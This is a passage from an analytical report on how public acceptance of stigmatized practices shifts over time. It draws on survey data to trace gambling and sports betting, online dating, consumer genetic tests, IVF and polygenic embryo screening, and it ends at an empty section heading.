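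Companies also tried to change the vocabulary of gambling. Cassidy trained and worked as a cashier in London betting shops, attended 30 industry conferences and interviewed 132 people in and around the business. She writes that American firms prefer "gaming" to "gambling", and researchers have since tested the effect of that substitution in experiments. "Problem gambling" replaced "degenerate gambler" in the 1980s, and Cassidy argues that the new term helped normalize everyone else's gambling by attributing the trouble to an abnormal few. In 2014 an MGM Resorts executive told Japanese legislators, who were considering casinos, that addiction was a brain disorder that would exist with or without legal gambling. An online gambling executive admired the phrase "promoting responsible gambling" and asked whether a company would rather have that or "preventing problem gambling".

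Her interviews show what the industry intended, not what the public came to believe. But the strategy makes sense under the Stockholm group's theory that arguments about harm persuade nearly everyone, because harm attributed to a few sick people no longer counts against the product.

Sports betting went through a similar change of language. Petrotta's *Framing a vice* examined 27 years of congressional hearings, court documents and newspaper coverage. In the early 1990s, when Congress passed its ban, people mostly argued about protecting the integrity of the games. By the mid-2010s most betting was still illegal, but it seemed so ordinary that the Supreme Court's decision was eagerly accepted. Press coverage apparently changed before the law did, the reverse of the order Humphreys found for casinos in 1988. Petrotta's survey also suggested that the public was apathetic about the possible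 problems, though that apathy did not last.

### Approval since 2003

Gallup first put gambling on its annual list of moral questions in May 2003. Moore (2003), in *Public to Bennett*, reported that 63% of Americans called it morally acceptable and 34% morally wrong. The timing was unusual, since the press had just revealed that William Bennett, a former education secretary who wrote best-selling books on virtue, had a multi-million-dollar gambling habit. A 2025 review, Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors*, gives 63% as the reading for 2001, but Gallup's lists for 2001 and 2002 did not include gambling. These are the main readings since:

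| Year | 2003 | 2009 | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 63% | 58% | 67% | 69% | 71% | 71% | 63% | 57% |

Over 11 years, acceptance of gambling rose from a low of 58% in 2009 to 71%. It later fell from 71% to 57% in the four years to 2026. In log-odds, it fell about three times as fast as it rose (about 0.15 a year against 0.05). The fall is about twice the margin of error for a change between two such polls. The 2026 figure is a record low, but it is only one point below the 2009 figure, which is not a statistically significant difference. Acceptance recovered from the 2009 low, and it may do so again.

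Gallup's two options, "morally acceptable" and "morally wrong", hide a good deal of indifference. Evans (2026) reports in *Americans are less likely than people in many other countries to...* that when a 2025 Pew survey also offered "not a moral issue", half of Americans picked it. Another 20% called gambling morally acceptable, and 29% called it wrong, up from 24% in 2013. Many of the people in Gallup's 71% may have been indifferent to gambling rather than in favor of it, and indifferent people can change their answer easily.

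The same survey covered 25 countries, and in many of them about half of adults or more called gambling immoral, including 89% in Indonesia, 83% in India and 71% in Italy. Italy has one of Europe's largest legal gambling markets, so a country can license gambling widely while most of its people still think it is wrong.

Pew Research Center's *Growing shares of Americans view legal sports betting as bad for society and sports* reports that the share of U.S. adults who said it was bad for society that sports betting is now legal in much of the country rose from 34% in July 2022 to 43% in the summer of 2025. In 2025, only 7% called it good, and half said neither. That survey included 9,916 adults and had a margin of error of 1.3 points, so the nine-point rise is too large to be explained by sampling error.

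Over those three years, the share of adults who had bet on sports online in the past year rose from 6% to 10%, according to the full results from Pew Research Center (2025). Betting in person stayed at 8% and betting with friends or family at 15%. Online betting spread while opinion turned against legalization, including among sports bettors. The share of them who thought legalization was bad for society rose from 23% to 34%, according to Pew Research Center's *Across demographic groups, more Americans now see legal sports betting as bad for society*.

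The largest change was among the young. In 2022, 23% of adults under 30 thought legal sports betting was bad for society, compared with 45% of those 65 and over. By 2025 the share among the young had risen to 41%, and the gap between the two groups had shrunk from 22 points to eight. The 2022 figures could have supported a forecast that opinion would grow more tolerant as older people died and younger ones took their place, but that forecast relied on young people keeping their views and would have failed within three years.

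Gallup's surveys suggest that gambling overall has become less common, with the share of adults who said they had gambled in the past year falling from 64% in 2016 to 45% in 2026. In the 2026 survey, only 14% had gambled in person at a casino, less than half the 2003 share, and 31% had bought a state lottery ticket, which majorities did through the 1990s. Some of the decline may reflect reluctance to admit gambling. When Gallup asked the same questions online, without an interviewer, 53% said they had gambled, and 21% reported betting on sports, compared with 15% by telephone. But 53% is still well below the 64% who reported gambling by telephone in 2016, so gambling itself has almost certainly declined. The industry's revenue has grown anyway, and Gallup suggests that a smaller group may be gambling more often or spending more.

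### Why opinion turned

Part of the fall reflects a wider trend. Between 2022 and 2026, acceptance of gambling fell by 14 points in Gallup's polls, while acceptance of having a baby outside marriage fell by 12 and acceptance of gay or lesbian relations by nine. By this rough comparison, causes specific to gambling account for only a few points of its fall. But the comparison exaggerates the general trend, because acceptance of both other items was at or near its peak in 2022, and attitudes to extramarital affairs have barely changed.

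Axios' *Americans' morals hit a puritanical streak* (2026) links the change to a Republican resurgence, growing religiosity among young men and a conservative backlash over LGBTQ issues. That explanation fits sports betting poorly, because the share of Democrats and Democratic leaners who told Pew that legal sports betting was bad for society rose by 12 points, while the share of Republicans rose by five. Alcohol may be a closer parallel. *Americans Are (Still) Drinking Less than Ever Before* (Mosbergen, 2026) reports that only 54% of Americans said they drank in July 2026, matching the lowest figure since Gallup began asking in 1939, and that experts attribute this to growing awareness of the health risks. Some Americans may likewise be turning away from gambling because they think it is harmful, without having become more puritanical.

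Hollenbeck and colleagues found evidence of such damage in a large panel of consumer credit records. Because states legalized sports betting at different times and in different ways, the researchers could compare states that had any legal sports betting with states that had none, and states that allowed online betting with states that didn't. By the end of the study period, eight states allowed only in-person betting, three allowed only online betting and 21 allowed both, according to UCLA Anderson Review. They left out Nevada, where sports betting had been legal since the 1940s.

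The published version of *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* reports that average credit scores fell by 0.7 points where any sports betting became legal and by about 12 points where online betting did. Bankruptcies, debts sent to collection agencies and missed payments on credit cards and car loans all rose. *The Consequences of America's Big Bet on Sports Gambling*, in The Regulatory Review, summarizes research on household finances suggesting that the harm falls particularly on people with low incomes and little savings.

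The 12-point figure deserves some suspicion because it is an average over everyone with a credit record, most of whom don't bet. If about 10% of adults bet online, as Pew found in 2025, and the whole effect falls on them, the average online bettor would have lost some 120 points on a scale that runs from 300 to 850. Even if twice as many people bet in those states, each would have lost 60 points on average. Either a minority of bettors severely damaged their credit, or the estimate includes some other difference between the states that allowed online betting and those that didn't. The direction of the effect seems more certain than its size. In *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, a report for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, Mandel (2025) takes a more relaxed view. He treats sports betting as a new kind of discretionary spending, although he agrees that governments need to monitor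 problem gambling and support those it affects.

Harm from gambling also takes time to show. Grinols and Mustard (2004), in *Casinos, Crime, & Community Costs*, studied American counties from 1977 to 1996 and found that casinos had little effect on crime when they opened but a growing effect in later years. They attributed about 8% of crime in casino counties in 1996 to the casinos. A similar delay would help explain why moral acceptance of gambling held steady for four years after the 2018 ruling before falling.

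Most people who changed their minds about gambling probably did not do so because of something that happened at home. In Gallup's 2026 telephone survey, 9% of adults said gambling had caused problems in their family. The figure was 4% or 5% from 1989 to 1996 and has been between 6% and 9% since. The share who say they sometimes gamble too much, 3%, has hardly changed either. If harm explains the change in opinion, most people must have learned about it from the news or from acquaintances.

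Some of that news was about cheating. In April 2024 the National Basketball Association (NBA) banned the player Jontay Porter for life for passing information to bettors, and in October 2025 federal prosecutors charged an NBA player and a head coach in separate gambling cases. These scandals revived the argument about the integrity of the games that Petrotta found in the early 1990s. *Analyzing Media Conversations Around Sports Gambling Within the Context of Vulnerable Audiences* (Fox, 2026), an undergraduate thesis based on 105 newspaper articles from 2023 and 2024, concludes that reporters wrote much more about regulation and scandals than about vulnerable people. The scandals are unlikely to be the main reason opinion of legal betting worsened, because the share of Americans who thought it bad for sports rose by seven points, slightly less than the rise in the share who thought it bad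 for society. The October 2025 charges also came too late to affect Pew's survey, though they could have contributed to the drop Gallup recorded the following May.

Advertising is the hardest explanation to assess. If the legitimation account is right, advertising should have helped by making betting look like ordinary entertainment, but opinion fell despite plenty of it. *From Picks to Posts*, by Stokowski and Corr, analyzed 38,925 posts on the social network X by prominent betting accounts and found that they mostly presented betting as opportunity, strategy and entertainment. People may also have grown sick of the advertisements. Pew's and Gallup's figures cannot separate that irritation from worry about the gambling. Comparing opinion in states with and without legal online betting would be a start, although national broadcasts carry the advertisements everywhere.

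Some companies have since argued that their products are not gambling. In 2025 the prediction market Kalshi, which operates under a federal license for trading in commodity contracts, began selling contracts on the results of games, including in states where sports betting was illegal. Several states objected that this was unlicensed gambling, while the company maintained that its customers were trading. Customers who agree with the company might sincerely tell a pollster that they never gamble.

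## Case history: online dating

Unlike casinos and sportsbooks, which needed changes in the law before they could spread, dating websites were legal from the start, so their history better shows what technology and familiarity can do on their own. Many more Americans now use these sites, and fewer look down on the people who do. But use and opinion did not change together, and some of the prejudice remains.

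### When the stigma period began

People used advertisements and computers to find partners long before the web. *The Virtues and Downsides of Online Dating* (Anderson, Vogels and Turner, 2020) traces personal advertisements back to around the 1700s and mentions dating services that used videocassettes. In 1965 Harvard students started Operation Match, which charged customers three dollars to fill in a questionnaire and used a computer to pair them. A small number of people met on text-based bulletin boards before the web, according to Stanford News' *Meeting online has become the most popular way U.S. couples connect*. Around 1995, web browsers that could display pictures let daters search through photographs.

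Anyone who wants to say how long online dating took to become normal has to pick one of these dates as the start. Suppose the finish is 2013, roughly when meeting online overtook meeting through friends among new heterosexual couples in the United States:

| Start of the clock | Years until 2013 |
|---|---|
| Personal advertisements, 1700s | About 300 |
| Operation Match, 1965 | 48 |
| Graphical web browsers, 1995 | 18 |
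| Tinder, 2012 | 1 |

Writers who say online dating took about two decades to become normal are counting from the 1990s. That is reasonable if people objected to the web itself. If they objected to couples meeting without a friend or relative to vouch for either of them, the stigma is as old as the personal advertisement. The end date of 2013 is also arbitrary, because it marks a milestone in adoption and doesn't show when the stigma ended, or whether it has. A forecaster who applies the twenty-year figure to AI companions is relying on the same start and end dates.

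### How many couples meet online

The best evidence on adoption comes from two national surveys, in 2009 and 2017. Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen (2019), in *Disintermediating your friends*, asked people to write the story of how they met their partner and give the year. They sorted about 5,500 stories from people in heterosexual couples into categories such as friends, family, work and online. A story could count in several categories, for example if a friend had passed on someone's dating profile. When a new coder reclassified a sample of the 2009 stories, the results for meeting online matched the originals almost perfectly.

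Two surveys give a history going back to 1940 because each couple's story has a year attached. Among heterosexual couples who met in 1995, 2% met online. The share reached about 22% by 2005, stayed there until 2009, and then rose to 39% for couples who met in 2017. Over the same 22 years, the log-odds of meeting online rose by an average of about 0.16 a year, while the share who met through friends fell from 33% to 20%. About 65% of same-sex couples who met in 2017 met online, similar to the figure in the 2009 survey.

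People were recalling events that were sometimes decades old, and they tend to forget the part friends played. That error would make the real decline in meeting through friends steeper than the measured one. Breakups could also have skewed the results, but Rosenfeld and colleagues found that how couples met made no difference to whether they stayed together. A larger worry is that only 11% to 13% of the people originally approached ended up in the surveys, counting everyone who declined to join the panel. Some of the recorded rise in meeting online may also reflect a growing willingness to admit it.

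The 39% covers only couples who met in 2017, though people often quote it as the share of all couples. *From Looking for Love to Swiping the Field* (McClain and Gelles-Watnick, 2023) reports that in 2022 only 10% of Americans with a spouse or partner had met that person on a dating site or app. The Atlantic's *The 5 Years That Changed Dating* quotes the editor of the *New York Times* wedding column, who wrote in 2012 that most couples still said they had met through friends or family, or in college. Those couples had mostly met some years before, so wedding pages also lag behind changes in how people meet.

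Figures for later years are much weaker. Global Dating Insights' *Online Dating Now Dominates Relationship Building, Study Shows* credits the journal that published the 2019 study with a finding that 60% of couples met online in 2024, but the study's data end in 2017. *How Couples Meet and Stay Together 2017* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2023) describes follow-up interviews with 2,107 of the 2017 respondents in 2020 and 1,722 in 2022, but the pandemic had left few new couples to study. *Singleness and The Pandemic Dating Recession* (Rosenfeld, 2025) found that only 3.2% of relationships in 2022 were less than a year old, compared with 5.5% in 2017. The 2022 share is about 40 couples, and a result of 50% from a sample that small has a margin of error of about 15 points.

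Daily Citizen's *Most American Couples Meet Online, Survey Shows*, from the conservative Christian group Focus on the Family, reports that more than half of couples who met in 2021 met online. It cites Rosenfeld as saying that only 25% to 30% of couples meet on dating apps, a share that has hardly changed since 2017. The rest of those who met online did so through social media and other forums. If that is right, online dating proper may have stopped growing several years ago.

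### What people think of online daters

Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2005, 2013 and 2015 whether they agreed with several statements about online dating. Smith (2016), in *15% of American adults have used online dating sites or mobile dating*, gives the results, which are comparable over the whole decade only for people who used the internet:

| Share of internet users | 2005 | 2013 | 2015 |
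|---|---|---|---|
| Agree it is a good way to meet people | 44% | 59% | 62% |
| Agree people who use dating sites are desperate | 29% | 21% | 19% |
| Have used a dating site | 11% | 11% | 14% |

In 2015, 59% of all adults called online dating a good way to meet people, and 23% called its users desperate. Comparing these figures with the 2005 and 2013 columns would wrongly suggest that approval had stalled and contempt had started to rise.

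Between 2005 and 2013, opinion of online dating improved a good deal, although the share of internet users who had tried a dating site did not change. From 2013 to 2015, the share of all adults who had used a dating site or app rose from 11% to 15%, and the share who had used a phone app rose from 3% to 9%. The share who called users desperate was 23% in both years. Contempt for online daters has therefore fallen much less than online dating has grown. In log-odds, approval among internet users rose by about 0.07 a year over the decade, a little faster than approval of gambling rose before 2020.

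In 2019, 30% of adults told Pew they had used a dating site or app, up from 15% in an earlier survey. Anderson and colleagues warn that some of this increase may be due to Pew changing the wording and moving from telephone to web interviews. In the 2019 survey, 54% said relationships that start online are just as successful as those that start in person, while 38% said they are less successful.

Since then, most measures have stopped rising. Use was still 30% in 2022, and the share who thought dating sites and apps were a safe way to meet people had slipped from 53% to 48%. The polling firm SSRS asked similar questions more recently in *The Public and Online Dating 2026* (2026) and found that 37% had used a site or app, the same as in 2024. Over those two years, the share who thought it safe to meet someone from an app fell from 61% to 57%, and the share who thought online relationships just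 as successful fell from 61% to 58%. The margin of error on these changes is about 3.5 points, so the first drop is barely statistically significant and the second is not.

### Why the gap between users and non-users proves little

In Pew's 2015 survey, 80% of people who had used online dating called it a good way to meet people, compared with 55% of those who hadn't. People who already think well of online dating are more likely to try it, and that alone could produce the gap, so the survey doesn't show that trying it changes people's minds.

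Pew found that 80% of people who had used online dating thought it was a good way to meet people, compared with 55% of those who hadn't. This gap could appear even if using online dating changed nobody's mind. Suppose that 590 of 1,000 adults already think it is a good way to meet people and 410 don't. If one in five of the first group tries it (118 people) and about one in 14 of the second group does (29 people), then 80% of the 147 users approve, as do 55% of the 853 non-users.

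Some direct evidence of this kind of selection comes from *Exploring Prejudice Toward Tinder* (Sciara, Contu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 206 single young adults in Italy. The more prejudiced they were against Tinder users, the less interested they were in using a dating app in the future (a correlation of −0.33). SSRS (2026) reports that 15% of current users think it unsafe to meet someone from an app, compared with 27% of former users and 53% of people who have never used one. Former users may be warier than current users because people who had bad experiences left.

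Recent users are also more critical on some questions. In 2022, about four in ten past-year users of dating sites or apps told Pew Research Center that these platforms had made it harder to find a long-term partner, compared with 19% of people who had never used one. This gap too may reflect selection, since people who found a partner quickly have stopped using the apps.

Even if using online dating makes people view it more favorably, wider use would not move public opinion far. If experience accounted for the whole 25-point gap in approval between users and non-users, doubling users from 15% to 30% of adults would raise overall approval by less than four points.

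### The prejudice that remains

In 2019, Rosenfeld told Stanford News that the stigma of meeting online "seems to have worn off". His surveys had measured how couples met, though, and not what other people thought of them. Sciara and colleagues tested the second question in an experiment with 481 young adults in Italy. Everyone read about the same couple and saw the same photographs, but the researchers told some participants that the pair had met in a bar, others that they had met on Facebook, and the rest that they had met on Tinder. Participants then rated the couple on nine-point scales:

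| | Bar | Facebook | Tinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative traits, such as likely infidelity | 4.65 | 5.13 | 5.30 |
| Positive traits, such as real feelings | 6.35 | 6.26 | 6.22 |
| Would openly tell others how they met | 6.91 | 5.85 | 5.38 |

Participants thought worse of the couples who had met online, by about half a standard deviation, but they rated all three couples' feelings as equally real. Ratings of negative traits did not differ significantly between the Facebook and Tinder couples, so the prejudice seems to be against meeting online in general. The largest effect was on openness, because participants expected the online couples to be embarrassed. The experiment shows that a mild stigma can survive among people in their early twenties, a third of whom had used a dating app. It used a convenience sample, mostly of students, and a single experiment can't show whether the prejudice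 is growing or shrinking.

People who use online dating can be embarrassed by it too. VICE's *Turns Out You’re Not the Only One Hiding Tinder in a Folder* cites a YouGov poll in which 53% of millennials said they would be embarrassed to admit meeting a partner through a dating app, while 50% had used one. In Pew's 2015 figures, 16% of online daters agreed that people who use dating sites are desperate.

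The evidence on whether couples who met online are worse off is mixed. Rosenfeld's American data showed no difference in relationship quality. An international study described in the Institute for Family Studies' *Couples Around the World Who Met in Real Life Are Happier* found that couples who met online were less satisfied and reported less intense love, even after the researchers adjusted for factors such as education.

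### Disenchantment with the apps

People can dislike dating apps without thinking less of those who use them. Rasmussen Reports' *Most Still Don’t Care for Dating Apps* (2026) found that 29% of Americans had a favorable opinion of the apps in July 2026 and 47% an unfavorable one, with the favorable share little changed since 2022. In Pew's 2019 survey, 45% of recent users said the apps had left them more frustrated, and 28% more hopeful. In 2022, 88% of recent users said the people they saw on the apps had disappointed them at least sometimes, though 79% had also felt excited. Barua (2026), in *Dating Apps Are Dying*, argues that so many choices make it harder to be curious about any one person. These objections are mostly about performance, since a better app could in principle resolve them.

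Investors have lost enthusiasm too. Medill, the journalism school at Northwestern University, reports that shares in the dating company Bumble fell by 91% from their 2021 peak and that the company then laid off 30% of its staff. But a falling share price reflects growth and profits more than approval. Sherwood News' *Online dating might be bad but young people aren't really leaving* found no clear sign of young people abandoning the apps. It notes that 79% of college students in a much-quoted survey said they did not use dating apps even monthly, but that the survey had no earlier figure for comparison. The SSRS figures also show little change, with 6% of adults using an app in January 2026 and 7% two years earlier.

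### What drove the change

Technology best explains the growth of online dating. Meeting online took off after the graphical web arrived, leveled off, and grew again once smartphones spread. Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute at least half of the growth between 2010 and 2017 to phone apps. But access alone was not enough. *Internet access and partnership formation in the United States* notes that home use of high-speed internet rose from 5% to 74% between 2000 and 2009, yet meeting online was flat for the last few of those years. Usefulness also mattered. Gay men and lesbians, who have fewer potential partners around them and so gain more from a large pool, took up online dating much earlier than heterosexuals did.

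Most of the change in opinion came before Tinder existed, so phones do not explain it. Exposure through friends is a more likely explanation. The share of people who knew someone who had used online dating rose from 31% in 2005 to 42% in 2013, and the share who knew someone in a long-term relationship that began online rose from 15% to 29%. Approval rose over the same years, and all three then roughly leveled off. Three surveys are limited evidence, and the influence could run the other way, because friends become more willing to say how they met once the stigma weakens. Exposure also differed by education, which complicates the explanation. In 2015, 58% of college graduates knew an online dater, compared with 25% of people with a high school diploma or less.

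The effect of marketing is the hardest to test, because Pew and SSRS did not ask what advertising people had seen. Among Americans who had used online dating by 2026, 48% had used Tinder, which has a reputation for casual sex, and 14% had used eHarmony, which has long advertised itself as a way to find a spouse. Tinder was also free and ran on phones from the start, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of image, but it suggests that convenience can make up for a poor reputation.

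## Case history: genetic testing and IVF

Genetic testing covers three practices with different histories. Doctors test patients for genes that cause disease, companies such as 23andMe sell kits to healthy people curious about their ancestry or health, and fertility clinics test embryos before implanting one. Embryo testing depends on IVF, an older practice that more people accept.

### The Huntington's test

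Huntington's disease is incurable and gradually damages movement, thinking and mood. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. According to *Risk perception before and after presymptomatic genetic testing for Huntington's disease*, two American hospitals began offering a predictive test in 1986. It relied on DNA markers near the gene and was 95% to 99% accurate. After researchers isolated the gene in 1993, a direct test could show with near certainty whether someone would develop the disease if they lived long enough.

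In surveys from the 1980s, before the Huntington's test existed, generally more than half of people at risk said they would take it. Far fewer did. *It's being part of the big picture*, a study of volunteers in Huntington's research, puts the share at 15% to 26%, and *Huntington's disease*, a 2024 primer for general physicians, puts it at under 20% in the UK.

People's stated intentions overpredicted use of the Huntington's test but did not underpredict it. *Protocol for stage 2 of the GaP study*, a research plan on genetic testing for a bone disease, reports that nobody who had said they did not intend to take the test went on to take it. The number of people who said they would take it was therefore an upper limit on the number who did.

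Disapproval does not seem to explain the low uptake of Huntington's testing. *Non-Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* lists worry about the effect on children, fear of a bad result and a preference for not knowing as reasons for declining. The primer attributes the low uptake mainly to the lack of any treatment that slows the disease. The melanoma gene test is more useful because doctors can watch carriers closely and remove tumors early. In Norway, 126 of 128 people offered that test took it, according to *Uptake of genetic counseling, genetic testing and surveillance in hereditary malignant melanoma*. The two rates are not directly comparable, since the Norwegians had contacted the clinic themselves, while the Huntington's figures include people who never contacted one. But the gap is so large that the melanoma test's greater usefulness probably accounts for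 some of it. If so, a treatment that slowed Huntington's would raise uptake quickly without anyone's moral views changing.

### 23andMe and the consumer kits

23andMe began selling its genetic test in 2007 for about $1,000. Customers spat into a tube and received reports on their ancestry and risk of various diseases. In November 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent 23andMe a warning letter ordering it to stop marketing the health reports, because the company had not shown they were accurate. The agency worried, for example, that a false positive for a breast cancer gene could lead a woman to have unnecessary surgery.

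The FDA's objection was about the tests' performance, and the company was able to answer it. It kept selling ancestry reports while it gathered evidence. According to Quartz's *The rise of the gene readers*, the FDA allowed it to report on some inherited mutations in 2015 and to offer ten health reports in 2017, with a disclaimer that they were not medical advice.

Sales of home DNA tests were slow for years and then grew very fast. The estimates below come from The Alcalde, a university alumni magazine (*How Did DNA Kits Become so Popular*); MIT Technology Review (*All the reasons 2018 was a breakout year for DNA data*, 2018, and *More than 26 million people have taken an at-home ancestry test*); and DNAeXplained, a genealogist's blog (*DNA Testing Sales Decline*, 2020).

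| Date | People who had taken a consumer test | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Over 1 million | The Alcalde |
| Early 2018 | 12 million | MIT Technology Review |
| Start of 2019 | More than 26 million | MIT Technology Review |
| Early 2020 | About 30 million | DNAeXplained |

These counts are rough, and estimates for single years disagree. Becker's Hospital Review's *Interest in direct-to-consumer genetic testing exploded in 2017* gives just over 4 million tests for 2017, while the company that makes the underlying technology put the number at 7 million. All the estimates show a boom, which MIT Technology Review attributes to heavy television and online marketing. Kits had also become much cheaper, selling for as little as $59, and the FDA had just allowed the health reports back on the market. Because price, advertising and regulation all changed within a few years, the sales figures cannot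 show how much each contributed.

Americans do not seem to have been embarrassed about using mail-in DNA kits. In Pew Research Center's *Mail-in DNA test results bring surprises about family history for many users* (2019), 15% of adults said they had used one. That would be about 38 million people, more than DNAeXplained counted worldwide half a year later. Some respondents may have been thinking of a relative's kit, but the figure shows no sign of the underreporting that shame usually causes.

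MIT Technology Review calculated that if the pace of 2018 continued, genetic testing databases could include more than 100 million people within 24 months. They added only about 4 million in 2019. In early 2020, 23andMe laid off 14% of its staff and Ancestry 6%, according to The Verge's *Layoffs at genetic testing companies reflect the changing market*.

Privacy was the explanation that got the most attention. In April 2018, Californian police arrested Joseph DeAngelo, the "Golden State Killer", after uploading DNA from a crime scene to a genealogy website and finding his distant cousins, so he could be identified without taking a test himself. Vox (2020) reported that concerns about access by police, outside companies and foreign governments had grown as more people bought kits. But sales reached a record in the 2018 holiday season, more than half a year after the arrest, so any effect on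 buyers must have been slow.

Sales of DNA tests may have fallen because most interested people had already bought one. CNBC's *How DNA-testing companies like Ancestry and 23andMe can survive* (2020) describes a theory that only 20 million to 30 million people were ever naturally curious enough to buy a test. Customers don't need a second test because their genes don't change, so sales would collapse once all of these people had bought one, even if they were all satisfied. The fall in sales is therefore weak evidence about acceptance. Casinos and dating apps, by contrast, depend on repeat customers. Ancestry did sell a subscription, but a genealogist in CBS News' *Americans are losing interest in at-home DNA ancestry testing* pointed out that it cost $400 a year, while the kit cost $60.

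In October 2023, 23andMe disclosed that hackers had broken into customer accounts using passwords stolen from other websites. They got into about 14,000 accounts and, through a feature that connects genetic relatives, obtained information on some 6.9 million people. The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and several state attorneys general urged customers to delete their data. By June, about 1.9 million customers, roughly 15% of the total, had asked the company to do so. That is a large response for a task that takes some effort, and it may understate the worry because many customers had probably forgotten they had an account. In July, a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, bought the business for $305 million.

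### IVF: a majority from the start

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through IVF, was born in England on July 25, 1978. In *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) treat IVF as proof that a resisted technology can quickly become normal. They cite a 1969 Harris poll in which most Americans objected to IVF and a poll a month after Brown's birth in which more than 60% supported it and would consider using it.

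Gallup polled even sooner, interviewing 2,684 adults by telephone between August 4 and 7, 1978 (Kiefer, 2003, *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*). Sixty percent favored IVF, 28% opposed it, and 53% said they would use it if they wanted a child and could not otherwise have one. The wording favored IVF. It asked whether people opposed the procedure because it was "not natural" or favored it because it would let infertile couples have children, which left no suitable answer for anyone who worried about the baby's health or discarded embryos.

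Majority acceptance therefore took at most nine years counting from the 1969 poll, and less than two weeks counting from the first birth. These polls don't show whether opinion shifted gradually during the 1970s or jumped when people saw a healthy baby. Either way, a majority approved of IVF before almost anyone had used it, so it isn't an example of the public getting used to a practice over decades of use. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?* uses IVF to reassure readers about gene editing, but concedes that the hostile coverage of 1978 did not reflect public opinion. The Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group wary of human genetic engineering, goes further in *Happy Birthday Louise* and accuses people who face opposition to cloning and "designer babies" of rewriting the history.

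Approval grew slowly after that. When Gallup first included IVF in its list of moral questions, in May 2024, 82% called it morally acceptable and 10% morally wrong (Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*). The rise from 60% to 82% over 46 years is about 0.024 a year in log-odds, a third of the rate for online dating between 2005 and 2015. This figure is approximate because the 1978 and 2024 questions differ, but Australian data give a similar rate. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001, or about 0.03 a year. Gallup left IVF off its 2026 list, so its series can't show whether approval of IVF has recently fallen along with approval of birth control.

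The American government stopped making new grants for IVF research in August 1975, and experiments virtually ceased, according to Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research*. An official ethics board recommended ending the ban in 1979, but federal money for this kind of work was still unavailable four decades later, according to The Conversation. Public approval grew and private clinics operated without that money, which is evidence against the idea that a practice needs official backing to become respectable.

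### Screening embryos

Fertility clinics have long checked embryos for abnormal chromosomes and for single-gene diseases such as cystic fibrosis. Several companies, including Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus, now also sell polygenic screening, which adds up the small effects of many common genetic variants to estimate an embryo's chances of, for example, developing heart disease or being tall (Live Science, 2026). An image of the Nucleus app in Noema's *Optimized Offspring* shows a predicted height, eye color and "IQ: +2 points". The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that the method is unproven and that doctors should not yet use it on patients.

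In January 2022, Meyer and colleagues asked each person in a national sample of Americans about either polygenic screening, gene editing or courses for the SAT college entrance test. For screening, 58% had no moral objection, compared with 41% for gene editing and 76% for SAT courses. The researchers then told people that the service would raise a child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%, and asked them to assume that it was free and safe and that they were already using IVF. Under those conditions, 38% said they were more likely than not to use screening.

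In the same experiment, participants who read that nine in ten prospective parents used screening were on average 5 points more willing to use it than those who read that one in ten did. The difference is small for such a large gap in popularity, though reading one sentence in a survey is a much weaker influence than having friends who have used screening.

Two later surveys separated diseases from other traits. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,427 Americans whether they approved of people selecting embryos on various grounds. *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits* (Awad, Colombatto and colleagues, 2026) asked 735 Americans whether they would test their own embryos if they were using IVF.

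| | Diseases and medical conditions | Other traits |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of selecting embryos (Furrer and colleagues) | Physical illness 77%, psychiatric illness 72% | Behavioral traits 36%, physical traits 30% |
| Would test own embryos (Awad and colleagues) | Heart disease 79%, impaired vision 55% | Low IQ 65%, antisocial behavior 58% |

The gap was much smaller in the 2026 survey. Its question was about avoiding a low IQ, while earlier surveys' questions were about choosing a high one. The researchers think this wording may explain much of the difference. Preventing a disadvantage sounds more like medicine than seeking an advantage does.

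Awad and colleagues also had a separate group of 732 Americans choose between pairs of embryos after seeing the test results. A raised risk of heart disease made people 40 percentage points less likely to pick an embryo, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *People say they would not want to test embryos*. The drop was 36 points for antisocial behavior, 32 for low IQ and only 19 for impaired vision. An experiment with 623 people in China gave similar results. People who hesitate to ask for information about IQ evidently still use it once they have it. If clinics included such predictions in every report, selection for traits could spread even if nobody became more comfortable with the idea. But the choices were hypothetical, and the researchers warn that real predictions of behavioral traits are much weaker than those in the experiment.

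Opinions on embryo screening are also easy to change. Furrer and colleagues randomly assigned another 192 people to rate 13 possible concerns, such as the encouragement of eugenics, either before or after giving their opinion. Approval was 71% among those who rated the concerns afterward and 43% among those who rated them first. Most of the difference was a rise in uncertainty, since disapproval rose only from 10% to 14%. With a sample of this size, the margin of error on the 28-point drop is about 13 points, but even a 15-point drop would be large. Many people who approve have probably not yet heard the arguments against screening.

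This makes it easy for either side to produce a favorable poll. The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, wants Congress to restrict embryo screening. Its *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (2025) reported that four in five Americans had at least some concern about the practice. But in the survey by Furrer and colleagues, 92% were at least slightly worried about the most common concern, and 72% approved of screening anyway. The Federalist's *4 In 5 Americans Are ‘Concerned’ About Silicon Valley’s Unregulated Embryo-Screening Scheme* (2025) gives more informative results from the center's poll. Most Trump voters wanted to outlaw screening for looks, personality or intelligence, and 37% wanted to outlaw it even for disease. Most Harris voters would keep screening for such traits legal but would not use it themselves.

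### Which objections lasted

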